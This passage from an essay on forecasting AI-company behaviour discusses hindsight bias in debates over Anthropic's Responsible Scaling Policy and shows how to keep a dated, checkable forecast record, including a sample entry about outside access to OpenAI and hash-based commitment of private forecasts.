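Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was after learning how it turned out. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky has written about it himself.

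Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. People who witnessed a conversation in 2024 could honestly make the same mistake when recalling it in 2026.

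This happened in another exchange about the RSP. After Anthropic explained that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, one commenter joked that people had told the company so all along. Someone else asked for examples, especially of anyone who had foreseen that Anthropic would become unable to rule out dangerous capabilities long before it could confirm them. One participant replied that he had thought at the time that the criteria were too ambiguous, but he couldn't recall any specific public comment.

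Anthropic had made almost exactly that prediction in its May 2025 footnote to version 2.2. Its critics had made less specific predictions, or had not kept a record of any specific ones.

### What Samin's post predicted

The commenter who questioned Yudkowsky's claim wrote that Samin had a much better right to say "I told you so". Samin had published a long criticism of Anthropic in November 2025, three months before version 3.0 appeared.

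On the RSP, he mostly described changes Anthropic had already made, such as removing a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. He concluded that Anthropic used the policy more to communicate than as a set of commitments it would follow when they were inconvenient, and he doubted that its governance would withstand strong pressure.

These statements are written and dated, and later events fit them well. Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far, and it removed the commitment that would have been most inconvenient to keep. But Samin gave no probability or deadline, did not predict that Anthropic would remove that particular commitment, and did not say what would prove him wrong. If Anthropic had kept the commitment through 2026, he could have argued that the real pressure had not yet arrived.

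The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar problem when the post appeared. He called "untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim" and asked how Anthropic compared with other AI developers or with companies in general. Samin was right to answer that a simple description of a complicated organization can still be true, but such a description is hard to score.

Samin deserves credit for publicly identifying the direction of change. He would deserve more if he had written a sentence such as "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2026 Anthropic will publish a version of the RSP without a general commitment to pause." That forecast would have scored 0.09.

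Other people left clearer evidence. Mowshowitz bet on "No" in Habryka's market, which at least shows which side he took on a written question. Habryka's comments about the security checklist are dated October 2023 and give a reason. He was right that the security conditions would not force a pause, but he did not say in those comments that Anthropic would remove the commitment altogether.

### Keeping a forecast record

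Samin's post asked Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Forecasters can do the same for their own opinions. A useful record contains the date, the exact wording of the question, the probability, the reasons for it, and what would change the forecaster's mind. For the question about outside access to OpenAI, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
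|---|---|
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Wording | By June 30, 2027, will at least one outside team publicly confirm that it has continuing access to OpenAI's systems, internal messages and staff, comparable to that of the company's own safety researchers, and that it is free to check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices? |
| Probability | 23% |
| Reasons | Altman pledged this kind of access in September, but the four agreements in November were much narrower. Dismissed researchers said that colleagues could not explain how the negotiations fitted the pledge. |
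| What would change it | If METR can read internal messages and choose whom to interview, raise it to about 60%. If Apollo's four months end and nothing follows, lower it to about 11%. |

The reasons matter because a forecaster can be right by accident. If OpenAI grants the access only because Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a forecaster who gave a high probability out of trust in Altman should not become more confident in his next promise.

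A forecaster who changes a probability should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. Unsuccessful forecasts have to stay too, because someone who makes twenty predictions and later shows only the best three will look more accurate than they are.

A forecaster who doesn't want to influence the developer can keep the forecast private and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word of the text would change the code. After the question is settled, the forecaster publishes the text, and anyone can check it against the code. The forecaster also has to say from the start how many hashed forecasts exist. Otherwise, they could hash one that predicts a breach and another that predicts compliance, then reveal only the one that turned out to be right.
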